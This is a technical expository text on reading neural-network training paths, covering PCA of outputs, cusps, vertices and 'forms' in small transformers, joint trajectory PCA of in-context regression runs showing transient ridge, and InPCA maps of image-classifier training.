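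cₖ = (2/T) × [∫ cos(πkt/T) γₖ(t) dt]² / ∫ γₖ(t)² dt

A value near 1 means that the coordinate follows the cosine expected of a random walk. The measure is easy to compute for a training run with evenly spaced checkpoints and, unlike the explained variances, it tests the shape of the path. A low value would rule out a plain random walk but would not show that training had stages.

An appendix to the first version by Hoogland and colleagues treats the Lissajous curves of a random walk as the null hypothesis and discusses artifacts of timescale. Because a random walk also produces these curves, any evidence for stages has to come from when the path turns and what the turn means. Repeating the analysis on part of the run tests the timing. In a random walk, the turn moves to the middle of whatever stretch one analyses, while a turn caused by a real change should stay near the same step. As for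 meaning, the tokens with the largest entries should share a feature that fits the proposed change, such as completing a repeated sequence. Hoogland and colleagues looked for both kinds of evidence at cusps, where the curve momentarily stops, and vertices, where its curvature peaks.

### What the published version kept

Essential dynamics disappeared from the paper as it developed. The abstract of a workshop version, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* (Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues), mentions only the local learning coefficient as the way to find stages. The journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), keeps the two transformers, the stage boundaries and most of the behavioural and structural measurements, but omits the PCA of outputs and the special points on its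 curves.

The stages did not depend on the missing analysis, and the journal version supports them with repeated runs. Hoogland and colleagues trained each transformer with five random seeds and found the first four language-model stages in every run. In three of the five runs, the last stage split into more than one. All five regression runs had the same five stages. This is better evidence than one output path could give, but it concerns the complexity curve and doesn't show whether the output paths would also have agreed across seeds. Other measures of the loss landscape do not always show the same boundaries. Statistics based on ordinary curvature showed only one of the regression transformer's four boundaries.

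The journal version does use PCA once, on the language model's positional embeddings, the vectors that represent the 1,024 positions in a text. Each plot shows the vectors from a single checkpoint, ordered by position. The plots came to resemble Lissajous curves during training, so Hoogland and colleagues compared the share of variance explained by the first component with the 61% expected of a random walk. By step 6,400 that share was 94.2%. They conclude that the vectors lie roughly along a line, possibly a curved one, which would make it easier for an attention head to attend to several recent tokens.

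## Cusps and vertices as markers of milestones

In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues used turns in a run's output path to look for milestones, the points at which a structure or behaviour has finished forming. The idea comes from developmental biology.

### Waddington's landscape

In *The Strategy of the Genes* (1957), the biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a hillside. The valleys branch on the way down, and the valley the ball ends up in represents the kind of cell it becomes, such as muscle or nerve. After a small push, the ball rolls back to the valley floor. A second drawing shows the hillside from below, where ropes tied to pegs, which represent genes, pull the surface into shape.

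For a neural network, the loss corresponds to height, the weights correspond to the ball's position, and the training data shape the surface. A single run has no counterpart to the branching, so the analogy here covers only the stages along one valley. A companion blog post, *stagewise development in neural networks*, explains that biologists who use this picture often place the start and end of a stage at critical points, where the slope of the surface is zero.

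Some simple networks fit this description. Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps, can linger near one critical point after another, so their loss falls like a staircase. Language models behave differently, according to the post: their loss curves have no such staircase, and their gradients stay well away from zero throughout training. If language model training has milestones, researchers need another way to find them, and Hoogland and colleagues proposed using the geometry of the output path.

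### Osculating circles

The osculating circle at a point of a curve is the circle that best fits the curve there, with the same tangent direction and curvature. The circle is small where the curve bends tightly, and its radius is infinite where the curve is straight.

Take the curve (t, 1 − t²), an arch with its top at t = 0.

| t | Point on the curve | Centre of the circle | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
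| −1 | (−1, 0) | (4, −2.5) | 5.59 |
| −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.75) | (0.5, −0.25) | 1.41 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.75) | (−0.5, −0.25) | 1.41 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (−4, −2.5) | 5.59 |

A vertex is a point where the curvature reaches a maximum or minimum, and this curve has one at t = 0. The slope there is zero and the second derivative of the height is −2, so the radius of curvature is ½ and the centre of curvature is (0, ½). Hoogland and colleagues derive the same centre, although a later sentence in their appendix gives (0, 1), which is the vertex itself.

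The centres of the osculating circles trace a second curve, the evolute, which here is (−4t³, ½ − 3t²). It rises to (0, ½), stops and goes back down, leaving a sharp point called a cusp. A vertex of the path therefore appears as a cusp of the evolute, which is easier to spot by eye than a peak in curvature. The path itself can also have a cusp, if it stops and sets off again in the opposite direction, and the osculating circle then shrinks to a point.

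Around a vertex, the path stays at an almost constant distance from the centre of the circle. On the arch, the squared distance from (0, ½) is exactly

t² + (½ − t²)² = ¼ + t⁴.

By t = 0.3 it has grown only from 0.25 to 0.258. Hoogland and colleagues describe such a stretch as a circular orbit around the particular function at the centre.

### A milestone while the loss is falling

Their toy model shows how a network could pass a milestone without any pause in the loss. The network adopts a heuristic that works on part of the data, and improves on that part until the heuristic yields no further gain. Learning has then reached a critical point for that part, but the total loss keeps falling because the network is still improving on the rest of the data.

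The arch can serve as a numerical example. Let its height be the network's output on the inputs that suit the heuristic, where the right answer is 1, and let its horizontal position be the output on the other inputs, where the right answer is 2. The total squared error is

(2 − t)² + t⁴.

The error on the heuristic's inputs, t⁴, reaches zero at the vertex, where its slope is also zero. The other term is still falling there at a rate of 4. The total error falls from 10 at t = −1 to 4 at the vertex and 2.3 at t = 0.5, and its curve doesn't show when the network finished learning the heuristic.

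The same idea might explain why the local learning coefficient gives sensible results midway through training, when the weights are not at a minimum of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the estimate may describe a different surface, on which the current weights are at a critical point. They leave this as an open question.

### Forms

A turn in a single plot is weak evidence, because projecting a path into two dimensions can create turns. Hoogland and colleagues therefore look for a "form", their term for a single point in output space that accounts for a cusp or vertex at the same moment in every pair of components. Three components give three plots (PC1–PC2, PC1–PC3 and PC2–PC3), and the centres of their circles should give consistent positions for the form.

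A random walk shows why this is stricter than asking for a turning point. In an ideal walk, the components are cosines with amplitudes 1, ½ and ⅓. If x is the first component, the others are

PC2 = x² − ½ and PC3 = (4x³ − 3x)/3.

The only vertex of the PC1–PC2 parabola is at x = 0, halfway through the walk. The PC1–PC3 curve has an inflection at that moment, where its curvature is zero, and its vertices come 32% and 68% of the way through. An ideal random walk therefore has no form, because the two plots have no vertex at the same time.

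The walk still comes fairly close to appearing to have a form. Like the PC1–PC2 plot, the PC2–PC3 plot has a vertex at the halfway point, though here it is a minimum of curvature, and in both plots the circle has radius ½ and is centred at the origin. Only the PC1–PC3 plot shows that the walk has no form, so an analyst who checked only the other two could mistake the walk's average position for one.

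Exact agreement in all three plots is impossible for any path that is still moving. Let (v₁, v₂, v₃) be the arrow from the path to the supposed form and (u₁, u₂, u₃) the path's velocity. A circle's radius is perpendicular to its tangent, so agreement in the PC1–PC2 plot means that v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ = 0, and agreement in the other two plots means the same for their pairs. These three equations imply that v₁u₁, v₂u₂ and v₃u₃ are all zero. In any plot where both velocity components are nonzero, the arrow must then have zero length, but a moving path cannot have a circle of zero radius. Agreement fails in a similar way when only one velocity component is nonzero.

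Real forms can therefore satisfy the condition only approximately. Each coordinate appears in two of the three plots, so it has two estimates. Hoogland and colleagues report pairs such as 45 and 45, or 109 and 99. For at least one coordinate, the two estimates must differ by at least a third of the radius of one of the circles, so whether a gap of 10 is small depends on the size of the circles. If the circles are tiny, the estimates will agree well simply because both centres are close to the path.

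### The forms in the two transformers

Hoogland and colleagues found two forms in their small language model and four in their regression transformer. The table pairs each form with a boundary from the complexity curve. The fourth column gives the period when the path roughly circles the form.

| Model | Stage boundary | Form's vertex | Period around the form | Vertex relative to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
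| Language | 6,500 | 7,000 | 6,500–10,000 | 500 steps later |
| Language | 17,000 | 17,700 | 17,500–25,000 | 700 later |
| Regression | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,800–2,600 | 1,500 later |
| Regression | 40,000 | 34,500 | 30,000–40,000 | 5,500 earlier |
| Regression | 126,000 | 106,100 | 90,000–125,000 | 19,900 earlier |
| Regression | 320,000 | 168,900 | 150,000–190,000 | 151,100 earlier |

The language model's forms match two boundaries well, but the other two, at 900 and 8,500 steps, have no matching form. Some of the agreement could be chance. A vertex placed uniformly at random in the first 17,700 steps would fall within 700 steps of a boundary 32% of the time, and two independent vertices would both do so 10% of the time.

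The match is poorer for the regression transformer. Its first form comes at two and a half times the step of the boundary, the next two come early, and the fourth is closer to the previous boundary than to the one at 320,000. Hoogland and colleagues link the fourth form to a possible extra stage that ends at 220,000 steps, where the complexity curve nearly levels off. But if such near-plateaus count as boundaries, every step between 23,000 and 320,000 is within a factor of 1.42 of a boundary, so any form in that range would match loosely. They also say the forms support the extra stages because each form falls inside one, but any step would fall inside some stage. Their summary table also lists the first two forms one stage earlier than their text does.

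The content of the forms is better evidence, at least for the language model. To read a form, Hoogland and colleagues looked at which of its 10,000 logits were unusually high or low. In the first form, high values tend to occur where the next token begins with a space, and low values where the next token continues the current word. They interpret this informally as a heuristic to keep words short. In the second form, high values often occur at repeated sequences, such as the second appearance of "Europa" in a passage about a space mission, 56 tokens after the first. The vertex at step 17,700 comes just after the stage in which the model's induction heads formed, so its timing is consistent with the content of the second form. The unusually low values are harder to explain, since the first five examples are all repeats of the symbol for an unreadable character.

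The first form adds little to ordinary PCA. Its coordinates are (99, −5, 14), so 98% of its squared length lies along the first component, and Hoogland and colleagues note that the form and the component have similar content. Someone reading the first component could have found the word-ending pattern without looking for a vertex. The second form, at (−21, 33, 30), mixes all three components, and its link to repeated sequences distinguishes it from the second component alone. The regression forms have no interpretation.

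Embryos are a useful comparison because biologists know many of their milestones from other evidence. *Topological packing statistics distinguish living and non-living matter* (2022) compares the arrangement of cells in a zebrafish embryo at 90 times and recovers a single curved path. One spike in the path's curvature, about 800 minutes after fertilization, coincides with the end of rapid cell growth on the embryo's ventral side. Later spikes are hard to match with any event because many independent processes are under way by then. The same may be true of spikes in the path of a large language model that is learning many things at once.

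### Smoothing and coarse checkpoints

Finding a vertex requires a second derivative, which can be estimated from three neighbouring checkpoints as γ(t − 1) − 2γ(t) + γ(t + 1). If each point has independent jitter of size s, this estimate has jitter of about 2.4s, which is usually far larger than the true bend across three checkpoints. The raw path would have spurious vertices throughout, so the analyst has to smooth it first.

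But smoothing can also determine the result. Suppose a path moves one unit across and one unit up at each checkpoint, then abruptly starts moving down instead of up. Gaussian smoothing of width σ turns this corner into a vertex whose circle has radius 1.25σ. The size of the circle, and therefore the position of any form at its centre, depends on the analyst's choice of σ.

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues increased the smoothing width σ from 50 at the start to 160 at step 30,000. If σ counts checkpoints saved every 10 steps, these widths are 500 and 1,600 steps, about the size of the gaps between the forms and the stage boundaries. If checkpoints were saved every 100 steps, the widths would be 5,000 and 16,000 steps, enough to blur the two forms together. The first form in the regression run is the least secure of the six. There, σ was probably at least 1,500 steps, while the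 path circled the form for only 800. The form also lies so close to the start of training that the smoothing window has few earlier checkpoints to average over, which can bend the smoothed path by itself.

Showing the unsmoothed path as well can help guard against such effects. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) smoothed their curves only lightly and put the raw data in an appendix, with a warning that PCA of time series "requires care". Repeating the analysis with σ halved and doubled would test whether a vertex stays at the same step.

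Widely spaced checkpoints make smooth turns look sharp. If one samples the arch (t, 1 − t²) only at t = −2, 0 and 2 and joins the points with straight lines, the rounded top becomes a 53° corner. Olsson and colleagues plotted language-model paths that had a sharp point near the improvement in in-context learning, but Hoogland and colleagues found a smooth vertex there when the checkpoints were closer together. The paths did turn at that point, but the sharpness of the turn was not evidence that the network had changed abruptly.

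The choice of inputs can create vertices too. A circular path has the same curvature everywhere, but stretching it by 10% in one direction makes an ellipse with four vertices. Adding more inputs of one kind stretches output space in much the same way. A vertex should therefore be treated as a property of the network only if it is still there when the inputs are changed.

Nobody appears to have replicated the forms or published a false-positive rate for them, and the companion post says they need "many more sanity checks". Vertices can also line up by chance. Suppose that each of the three plots has three vertices at independent random times, and that an analyst counts a match when a vertex in the first plot has a vertex within 5% of the run's length in both of the other plots. Each vertex in the first plot then has an average of 0.3 vertices close enough to match in each of the others, which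 gives roughly 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.27 accidental matches per run before any check of the coordinates. Real plots share components, so their vertices are not independent and the true rate could be higher or lower. One could measure it by running the whole search on matched random walks, with the same jitter, smoothing and tolerances.

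## Comparing a family of runs in one set of components

If a bend in a run's path reflects something the network learned, changing the training data should move or remove the bend in a predictable way. Testing this requires plotting several runs on the same axes. Separate PCAs give each run its own axes, with arbitrary signs, so joint trajectory PCA computes one set of components for the whole family.

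### Joint trajectory PCA

The analyst chooses inputs that suit every run, records the outputs of every run's checkpoints on those inputs, and stacks the resulting vectors in one table. The analyst then computes the coordinates as for a single run, except that the average vector and the components come from the whole table.

Each run becomes a curve on the same axes. The components now reflect differences between runs as well as change over time, and a run that moves further has more influence on them.

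Carroll and colleagues adapted this method from research on recordings of neurons and applied it to transformers learning a larger version of Hoogland and colleagues' regression problem. In this version, each sequence has 16 pairs (x, y), each x has eight numbers, and the noise has variance 0.125. A task, **t**, is the list of eight weights that relates y to x. Hoogland and colleagues had drawn a new task for every sequence, whereas Carroll and colleagues fixed a set of M tasks before training and drew each sequence's task from that set. They trained about two dozen transformers, each with 2.65 million weights, for 150,000 steps. M ranged from 1 to 32,768 (2¹⁵), and one further run had an unlimited supply of tasks.

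Each larger set contained all the tasks in the smaller ones, and one "root" task belonged to every set. The shared inputs were 512 fresh sequences from the root task. Each checkpoint made 16 predictions per sequence, which gave a vector of 8,192 numbers. With 2,203 checkpoints per run, the table had about 53,000 rows. Carroll and colleagues kept only the predictions of y, the kind of output that the training loss measures.

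### Two ideal predictors

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set-up and compared transformers with two ideal predictors. Both predictors estimate the task from the earlier pairs and apply the estimate to the new x.

Ridge regression is the best predictor when tasks come from the full normal distribution. Its estimate is

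**t̂** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where the rows of X are the earlier x's, Y lists the earlier y's, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. This is a least-squares fit pulled slightly towards zero. It makes no use of the training tasks, so it works just as well on new ones.

The discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE, is the best when only the M training tasks can occur. It averages those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit the earlier pairs:

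**t̂** = Σ wₘ**t**ₘ / Σ wₘ, with wₘ = exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − **t**ₘ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Suppose a task is a single number, the training tasks are 1 and −1, and the only pair so far is x = 1, y = 0.5. Ridge estimates 0.5/1.125 = 0.44. dMMSE gives task 1 a weight of e⁻¹ and task −1 a weight of e⁻⁹, so its estimate is 0.999. If the true task is 1, dMMSE is almost exactly right after one noisy example. But if the true task is 0.5, which is not a training task, dMMSE will stay near 1 however many examples it is given, while ridge will approach 0.5.

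On a training task, the two predictors converge as examples accumulate, so they differ most early in a sequence. They also become more alike as M grows, because the training tasks cover more of the space of possible tasks. For any finite M, dMMSE still has the lower expected loss on the training distribution.

Carroll and colleagues computed the outputs of both predictors on the 512 sequences and projected them into the plot after running PCA, so the predictors had no influence on the components. If a component separates the two predictors, the transformers' outputs must have varied along that direction.

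### From one task to infinitely many

Carroll and colleagues also measured a network's loss on sequences from new tasks to find out whether the network had learned a general method. They call this out-of-distribution loss.

| Training tasks | Loss on new tasks | Step at which it was lowest | Predictor the final network resembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Lowest almost at once | 0–40 | dMMSE |
| 6–8 | Fell partway to ridge's, then rose | 1,360–1,860 | dMMSE |
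| 16–46 | Fell towards ridge's, then rose to dMMSE's | 2,570–3,300 | dMMSE |
| 64–128 | The same | 9,200–14,700 | dMMSE |
| 182–256 | Fell, then rose partway | 24,900–29,700 | Something between the two |
| 362 or more | Fell to about ridge's and stayed there | 28,300 or later | Ridge |

The curves in the plane of the first two components follow the same order. With few tasks, a run goes straight to its dMMSE point. As the number of tasks grows, the path bends further towards ridge before turning to dMMSE. With 362 or more tasks, it goes to ridge and stays there. Carroll and colleagues call the temporary approach to ridge "transient ridge".

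Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) had already found the rise and fall in performance on new tasks in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*. They called it forgetting and saw it in runs with 128 to 2,048 tasks. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold for lasting generalization between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks in an eight-layer transformer, far above the 362 tasks that Carroll and colleagues found for a two-layer transformer. The order of outcomes therefore holds more generally than the task counts at which they occur.

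PCA also shows the change on a task the networks had trained on. The first component rises and falls with the loss on the root task, so it mostly measures progress. The second tracks the difference between dMMSE and ridge. Its largest entries are for the third, fourth and fifth predictions in a sequence, where there are too few examples to determine eight weights and the choice of predictor matters a lot.

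### Reading a plot with 27.5% of the variance

The two components explain 27.5% of the variance. Two components explain 76% for a single random walk, but the baseline for a family of runs is much lower. For 24 independent random walks that start at the same point in a space of very many dimensions, each leading component explains about 3.5% of the variance, so two explain about 7%. The observed share is about four times as large, so the runs had directions in common. Some of this is expected because they all started from the same weights and were learning to predict the same root task.

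A component can also explain little of the variance and still clearly separate two kinds of behaviour. Suppose the choice between two methods moves the outputs along one axis with a standard deviation of 10, while jitter moves them along each of 1,000 other axes with a standard deviation of 1. The first axis explains only 100/1,100, or about 9%, of the variance, although its standard deviation is ten times that of any other axis.

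The low share limits what one can infer from distances in the plot. Two points may coincide in the plane but be far apart in the other 8,190 dimensions, so a curve that passes near the ridge point might not belong to a network that behaves like ridge. Carroll and colleagues therefore measured the distances to both predictors in the full output space, and confirmed which networks resembled dMMSE at the end of training and which resembled ridge when their loss on new tasks was lowest.

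The bends need separate evidence, because PCA of a random walk also produces them. Independent walks from one starting point would appear in the leading components as straight rays, and runs that shared a single random walk would all bend at the same step. In this experiment, the step varied between runs, generally coming later with more tasks, and it coincided with the minimum of the loss on new tasks, which was computed on sequences not used in the PCA. Carroll and colleagues say they treat the bends as meaningful only because they coincide with this minimum.

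The plot depends on how the checkpoints are spaced. Logarithmically spaced checkpoints alone gave curves similar to the originals, which combined logarithmic and even spacing, but evenly spaced checkpoints alone gave noticeably different ones. The number of inputs mattered less, and 16 sequences produced a similar picture to 512. Three smaller transformers showed the same pattern, with slightly lower thresholds.

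### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Since dMMSE has the lower training loss, it is not obvious why a network would approach ridge at all. Carroll and colleagues' explanation comes from Bayesian learning, in which the learner keeps a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it as examples arrive. After n examples, the region around a solution w has a cost, equal to minus the logarithm of its probability up to a shared constant, of approximately

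n L(w) + λ(w) log n,

where L is the average negative log-likelihood per example and λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The solution with the lower cost is more probable. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so a simple, less accurate solution can lead at first and lose later.

Suppose dMMSE has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge but an LLC 20 higher.

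| Examples n | Advantage of dMMSE from loss, 0.01n | Advantage of ridge from complexity, 20 log n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 |

The two columns are equal near n = 19,800. The switch from ridge to dMMSE is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference between the columns. At 19,000 examples the odds favour ridge by about 1,100 to 1, and at 21,000 they favour dMMSE by more than 50,000 to 1. If more training tasks shrink the loss gap to 0.001, the switch happens at about 248,000 examples.

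With few tasks, dMMSE should be both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so training goes straight to dMMSE. With an intermediate number, dMMSE is more accurate but more complex, so training reaches ridge first. With many tasks, dMMSE's advantage in loss is so small that ridge remains preferred for a very long time.

Carroll and colleagues tested the parts of this account. The loss gap between the ideal predictors did shrink as M grew. The estimated LLC of networks that ended near dMMSE rose with M and passed the value for ridge at about the number of tasks where transient ridge began. They had expected it to keep rising, but it levelled off above 32 tasks, possibly because the networks only partly implemented dMMSE. Above the threshold, no network ended near dMMSE, so they could not estimate dMMSE's LLC there.

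Other work supports the general idea. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, found that both gradient descent and Bayesian learning moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones in a very small network. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the idea into a quantitative model for three kinds of task, including linear regression. They measured a predictor's complexity by the compressed size of its code and data, and assumed that evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of examples. With three fitted constants, the model's probability of memorization correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with how close real transformers were to the memorizing predictor. The fitted constants absorb whatever gradient descent contributes, so this result does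 not show that the trade-off follows from the training rule.

### Limits of the Bayesian account

The formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, includes the question of whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way. Either way, the formula cannot predict the timing here. Each training step used 1,024 sequences, so 19,800 examples would take 20 steps. The run with 128 tasks was closest to general performance at step 14,700, after about 15 million sequences. With an LLC gap of 20, a balance at that point would require a loss gap of only about 0.00002. Carroll and colleagues use the formula only to predict the order of events.

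An experiment with a different task suggests that learning speed plays a role. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, each of which is a table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one. Early in training, the networks learned a crude general method, which predicts each symbol according to how often it has appeared in the sequence so far. With fewer than about 94 chains, they next memorized the chains. With more, they next learned a better general method, which uses how often each symbol has followed the current one. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the development of this better method by rescaling some gradients, the threshold roughly doubled. The rescaling did not change what any setting of the weights computes, so the loss and LLC of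 every solution stayed the same, and a trade-off between those two quantities alone cannot explain the shift.

The Bayesian account also does not explain why runs above Carroll and colleagues' threshold never leave ridge. For any finite number of tasks, a more accurate solution should eventually replace it. Training may have been too short. Raventós and colleagues extended training of a small transformer from 500,000 steps to 2 million, and the threshold was still about 2,900 tasks. This is evidence against the short-training explanation but does not rule it out, because in Wurgaft and colleagues' model the time until memorization grows faster than the number of tasks and can approach infinity as the two predictors converge.

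Limited capacity is another possible explanation. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above a second boundary, at about 7,000 chains, their transformer would keep the better general method indefinitely. They attribute this boundary mainly to the difficulty of turning an internal code for a chain back into its probabilities. In the regression experiment, 256 tasks contain only 2,048 numbers, so a network with 2.65 million weights has ample room to store them, but it might still be unable to compute the dMMSE average accurately. Carroll and colleagues also consider that networks may become harder to change late in training, but they reach no firm conclusion.

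### Divergence from data and divergence from seed

Carroll and colleagues gave all their transformers the same initial weights and the same seed setting, so the curves start at the same point and separate because the training data differ. With only one run for each number of tasks, the experiment doesn't measure how far a curve would move under another seed. The particular tasks may matter too. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), which derives learning curves from equations, reports that its results fluctuate with the training data drawn, although the loss on new tasks rises with 10 training tasks and falls with 100.

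Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different seeds on the same set of 94 chains, a number close to their first boundary. Some networks soon developed the induction head that the better general method needs, while others still had not after 50,000 steps. The seed determined the outcome near this boundary, although the number of chains determined it well away from there.

A plot of diverging curves looks the same whether the divergence comes from the number of tasks or from the random seed. Including several seeds for each number of tasks in the joint trajectory PCA would let an analyst compare the distance between, say, the 128-task and 362-task curves with the spread among seeds at each task count.

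## The shared manifold of training in prediction space

Carroll and colleagues varied the training data and kept the architecture, optimizer and initial weights the same. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, instead trained thousands of image classifiers on the same images and varied almost everything else. Networks with different numbers of weights don't share a weight space, but their predictions on the same images can be plotted together. In that prediction space, most of the runs moved along much the same low-dimensional manifold, a curve or surface that may bend within a larger space.

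### Distance between two classifiers

A classifier's predictions on N images with C classes are a point in a space of N(C − 1) dimensions, because the probabilities for each image must sum to 1. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images in ten classes, so its prediction space has 450,000 dimensions.

Mao and colleagues mark two points in this space. "Ignorance" gives every class the same probability, and "truth" gives the correct class of every image a probability of 1. Networks usually start near ignorance, and training moves them towards truth.

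To compare two classifiers P and Q, they use the Bhattacharyya distance:

d(P, Q) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c)),

where pₙ(c) is the probability that P gives to class c for image n. The inner sum is the overlap between the two predictions for one image. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no possible class in common.

If a model gives an image's correct class probability p, its overlap with truth is √p and its distance from truth is −½ log p, which is half the cross-entropy loss on that image. With two classes, ignorance (equal probability for every class) is 0.347 from truth, and a model with p = 0.9 is 0.053 from truth. With ten classes, ignorance is 1.15 from truth.

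The logarithm matters because the probability of a prediction for the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities for each image, so the overlaps multiply too. If two models have an overlap of 0.9999 on each of 50,000 images, their joint overlap is 0.0067. With 0.999 per image, it is practically zero. The Hellinger distance, which depends on one minus the joint overlap, is close to its maximum in both cases, whereas the Bhattacharyya distance is 0.0001 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

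Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing probabilistic models*, met this problem in a model of magnetism. As they enlarged the grid of magnetic spins, the model's probability distributions became almost equally far apart, and a plot of them lost its structure. They solved this by computing the distance for k independent copies of a system, dividing by k, and letting k shrink to zero. If one copy has overlap b, then k copies have overlap bᵏ, and (1 − bᵏ)/k tends to −log b, which is again the Bhattacharyya distance, up to a constant factor. They built a method on this distance and called it intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), because physicists call a quantity "intensive" if it does not grow with the size of the system.

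### Progress from ignorance to truth

Networks train at different speeds, so two runs along the same path can look different when compared step by step. Mao and colleagues therefore compare runs at equal progress, measured as position on the shortest path from ignorance to truth.

The square roots of an image's class probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, because their squares add up to 1. With two classes, the sphere is a circle. Truth is at 0° and ignorance is at 45°, and a model that gives the correct class probability p is at the angle arccos √p. For p = 0.9, this is 18.4°. The model has covered 26.6° of the 45° from ignorance to truth, so its progress is 0.59.

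| Probability of the correct class | Distance from truth | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignorance) | 0.347 | 0 |
| 0.854 | 0.079 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.87 |
| 1 (truth) | 0 | 1 |

Progress over many images is the position of the point on the shortest path with the smallest average angle to the network's predictions. With two classes, this is the median of the progress on individual images, so a minority of badly wrong images has no effect. The result is similar with more classes. A ten-class model that is always certain has a progress of 1 if it is wrong on fewer than 68% of the images, although a single mistake makes its loss infinite. In the CIFAR-10 runs, progress followed the training error closely, with an R² of 0.95.

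The distance between two runs is the average Bhattacharyya distance between their points of equal progress, with interpolation between checkpoints. It is designed to exclude speed, so two runs can be close even if one took ten times as many steps.

### How InPCA makes a map

InPCA starts from a table D of the Bhattacharyya distances between all pairs of checkpoints and treats them as squared lengths. It centres the table by subtracting the average of each row and column and adding back the overall average, then multiplies by −½. If the entries of D were ordinary squared distances, the result W would contain the dot products of the centred points, and the rest of the method would be PCA. The kth coordinate of checkpoint i is

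Xᵢₖ = √|λₖ| Uᵢₖ,

where λₖ is the kth eigenvalue of W, ordered by size without regard to sign, and Uᵢₖ is the ith entry of its eigenvector.

Unlike the matrix of dot products in PCA, W can have negative eigenvalues. For example, suppose three models give the correct class of a two-class image probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The outer two are 0.511 apart, and the middle one is 0.112 from each. No three points in Euclidean space have these numbers as squared distances. The outer points would be √0.511 = 0.715 apart, so a point equally far from both would be at least 0.357 from each. Its squared distance from each would then be at least 0.128, which is more than 0.112.

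InPCA solves this with an axis along which squared differences are subtracted instead of added. It places the three models at −0.357, 0 and 0.357 on the first axis and shifts the middle one by 0.127 along this second axis. The squared distance from the middle model to either of the others is then 0.128 − 0.016 = 0.112, as required. Such axes are called time-like because time has the opposite sign from space in the distance formula of special relativity. The map reproduces every distance exactly if all the coordinates are kept.

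Quinn and colleagues illustrate the same geometry with biased coins. As one coin approaches always landing heads and another always landing tails, the distance between them grows without limit, but both stay within 0.347 of a fair coin. *Visualizing probabilistic models in Minkowski space with intensive symmetrized Kullback-Leibler embedding* (Teoh, Quinn and colleagues, 2019) explains why such a distance helps. Under the Hellinger distance, distributions that do not overlap are all equally far apart, so a faithful map of M of them needs M − 1 dimensions. A long path through many such distributions would curl into dimensions that a low-dimensional plot leaves out.

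Distances along a time-like axis are easy to misjudge by eye. In the map of the CIFAR-10 runs, the second component is time-like, and some models appear more than 4 units from truth although their Bhattacharyya distance from it is below 0.2.

Explained stress measures how well the first d coordinates reproduce the centred table W:

explained stress = 1 − √(Σₖ₍ₖ>d₎ λₖ² / Σₖ λₖ²)

In the three-model example, the eigenvalues are 0.255 and −0.011, so the first coordinate alone explains 96% of the stress. The formula squares the eigenvalues, so its results are not comparable with explained variance. For example, the first three components of a long random walk in many dimensions explain 83% of the variance but 92% of the stress.

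### The runs and their common dimensions

Mao and colleagues trained six architectures on CIFAR-10: a fully connected network, a vision transformer, and four networks built from convolutions, which apply the same small filter all over an image. Two of the four are residual networks that differ mainly in size. They also varied the learning rate and weight decay, used three optimizers, three batch sizes and ten random seeds, and trained with and without random crops and flips of the images. They started 3,120 configurations and kept 2,296, leaving out networks that failed to train. This gave 151,407 checkpoints, with more of them from early in training, when the predictions change fastest.

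A smaller experiment used ImageNet, with 13 runs of two residual networks and a vision transformer.

| Predictions on | Checkpoints | Dimensions of prediction space | Stress explained by 3 dimensions | By 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 151,407 | 450,000 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 151,407 | 90,000 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet training images | 792 | 50 million | 84% | 96% |

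The same three dimensions explain 76% of the stress across 2,296 runs. That would be unremarkable for a single run, since three dimensions explain 92% for a single random walk. But if the runs were independent random walks from one starting point, three dimensions would explain less than 0.1%, or about 13% for 13 walks, as on ImageNet. The runs clearly have directions in common. Some of this is unavoidable because they start near ignorance and train towards the same labels, so random walks without a destination are a lenient comparison.

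The first component mostly measures the distance from truth, which is the loss. To interpret the first three components together, Mao and colleagues built a new map from only four points: ignorance, truth, and two averages of models, one from early in training and one from late. They placed the real checkpoints on this map. For runs of one convolutional architecture, it preserved the distances about as well as the original map did. Three dimensions are therefore enough to describe the overall direction from ignorance to truth, how the paths leave ignorance, and how they approach truth.

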